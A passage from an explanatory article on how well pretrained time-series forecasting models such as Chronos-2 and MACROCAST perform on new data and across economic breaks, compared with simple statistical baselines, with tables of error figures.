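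Even a benchmark without leakage is a sample of past periods, and it can favor a model that fails after a break. Suppose a standard model always has an error of 1, while a pretrained model has an error of 0.9 in 95% of test periods and 2 in the 5% that follow a break. The pretrained model has a lower average error, 0.955, but its error after a break is twice the standard model's. Rankings also depend on which series are tested. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which 46% of the models tested could have come first on some selection of four datasets.

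### Tests on newly collected data

Michael and colleagues avoided some of this leakage by testing six pretrained models on two recently collected datasets. One contained two hours of traffic counts from an intersection in Iași, Romania, and the other contained 17 months of hourly electricity data from Poland in 2024–25. They also used daily prices from 1993 to 2025 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The table shows average percentage errors.

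| Data and forecast length | Chronos-2 | ARIMA | Other simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 10 seconds | 17% | 22% | 32% (average of the context) |
| Traffic, 30 minutes | 28% | Over 65% | Over 35% (average of the context) |
| Electricity, 12 hours | About 3.9% | 14% | 13% (average of the context) |
| Electricity, 4 weeks | 6.4% | 19% | – |
| SPY, 1 day | 0.82% | – | 0.79% (last value plus trend) |
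| SPY, 1 year | 8.64% | 9.68% | 9.74% (last value plus trend) |

The traffic and electricity results show that Chronos-2 can forecast series it has not trained on. They are weaker evidence about new regimes, because a lasting break is unlikely within two hours of traffic data or 17 months of electricity data. The simple methods it was compared with on electricity were also weak, since none of them just repeated the value from the same hour of the previous day or week. The SPY prices were not new, so leakage could have helped with the one-year forecasts.

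Accurate central forecasts did not always come with reliable ranges. In the 30-minute traffic forecasts, about 93% of outcomes fell outside TimesFM's 80% range, when only 20% should have. Chronos-2 stayed within 6 percentage points of the intended rate at every forecast length. The series was long enough for only two tests at 30 minutes, but the result is still a reason to check these ranges before using them to set spare stock.

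### Macroeconomic series across breaks

The most careful macroeconomic test is of MACROCAST, which Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar first trained only on artificial series. Each month, they trained it further on data simulated from econometric models fitted only to the figures available at that time. This prevented leakage from later events and data revisions.

The forecasts cover 123 monthly US series from August 1999 to December 2024, excluding outcomes for January to June 2020. The table shows the median typical error relative to that of an autoregression that uses only the previous month's value.

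| Model | 1 month ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.995 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.996 |
| Moirai 2 | 0.983 | 1.003 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 1.007 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.991 | 1.029 |

The gains were small for most series, though MACROCAST reduced the error of one-month-ahead employment forecasts by 25%. MACROCAST did best around the 2001 recession and the 2008–09 financial crisis, while the autoregression was hard to beat in the calm years between.

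MACROCAST's record on the Federal Reserve's main interest rate shows how the ranking can reverse. The model was far ahead when the central bank cut rates in 2008–09, which accounts for its good average score. It then did substantially worse than the autoregression in 2022–23, when rates rose steadily. A forecaster who chose it in 2021 for its past performance would have done so just before it fell behind. Stock and Watson found a similar reversal with the term spread.

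Carriero and colleagues also report a 2026 study by Guerrón-Quintana and colleagues in which Chronos-2's advantage over a Bayesian VAR was largest during crises. That agrees with MACROCAST's results for 2008–09, but Chronos-2's training data may have included those crises.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) may also have tested its forecasting model, BISTRO, on a period the model had trained on. *BISTRO* (2026), an article in the bank's quarterly review, reports that the model correctly predicted that the high inflation of 2021 would last, while standard benchmarks predicted a return to the mean. The bank built the model by training Moirai further on macroeconomic data, because the original had done poorly on such series. According to Koyuncu and colleagues, the training data covered 1984 to 2022, except for 1995, 2005 and 2015. If the version in the inflation test used the same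 data, it had already trained on the surge.

*Chronos-2* (2026) includes a test on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025. Using only each component's own past, the model did about as well as standard statistical methods. It was significantly more accurate when it forecast related components together, so the advantage came from information in other series, not from pretraining alone.

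Forecasters still need past data to choose a model and its settings, and Chen and Wang show how this can go wrong with transformers. They trained several from scratch on US inflation, industrial production and interest rates, and compared 192 configurations on forecasts for dates up to the end of 2019. The winner had a validation loss of 0.255, compared with 0.303 for an earlier, simpler version. In 2020–24, however, the winner's typical error averaged 0.987 times that of repeating the last value, compared with 0.926 for the simpler version and 0.795 for a penalized linear model. The winner forecast inflation and production better than the simpler version did, but interest rates much worse.
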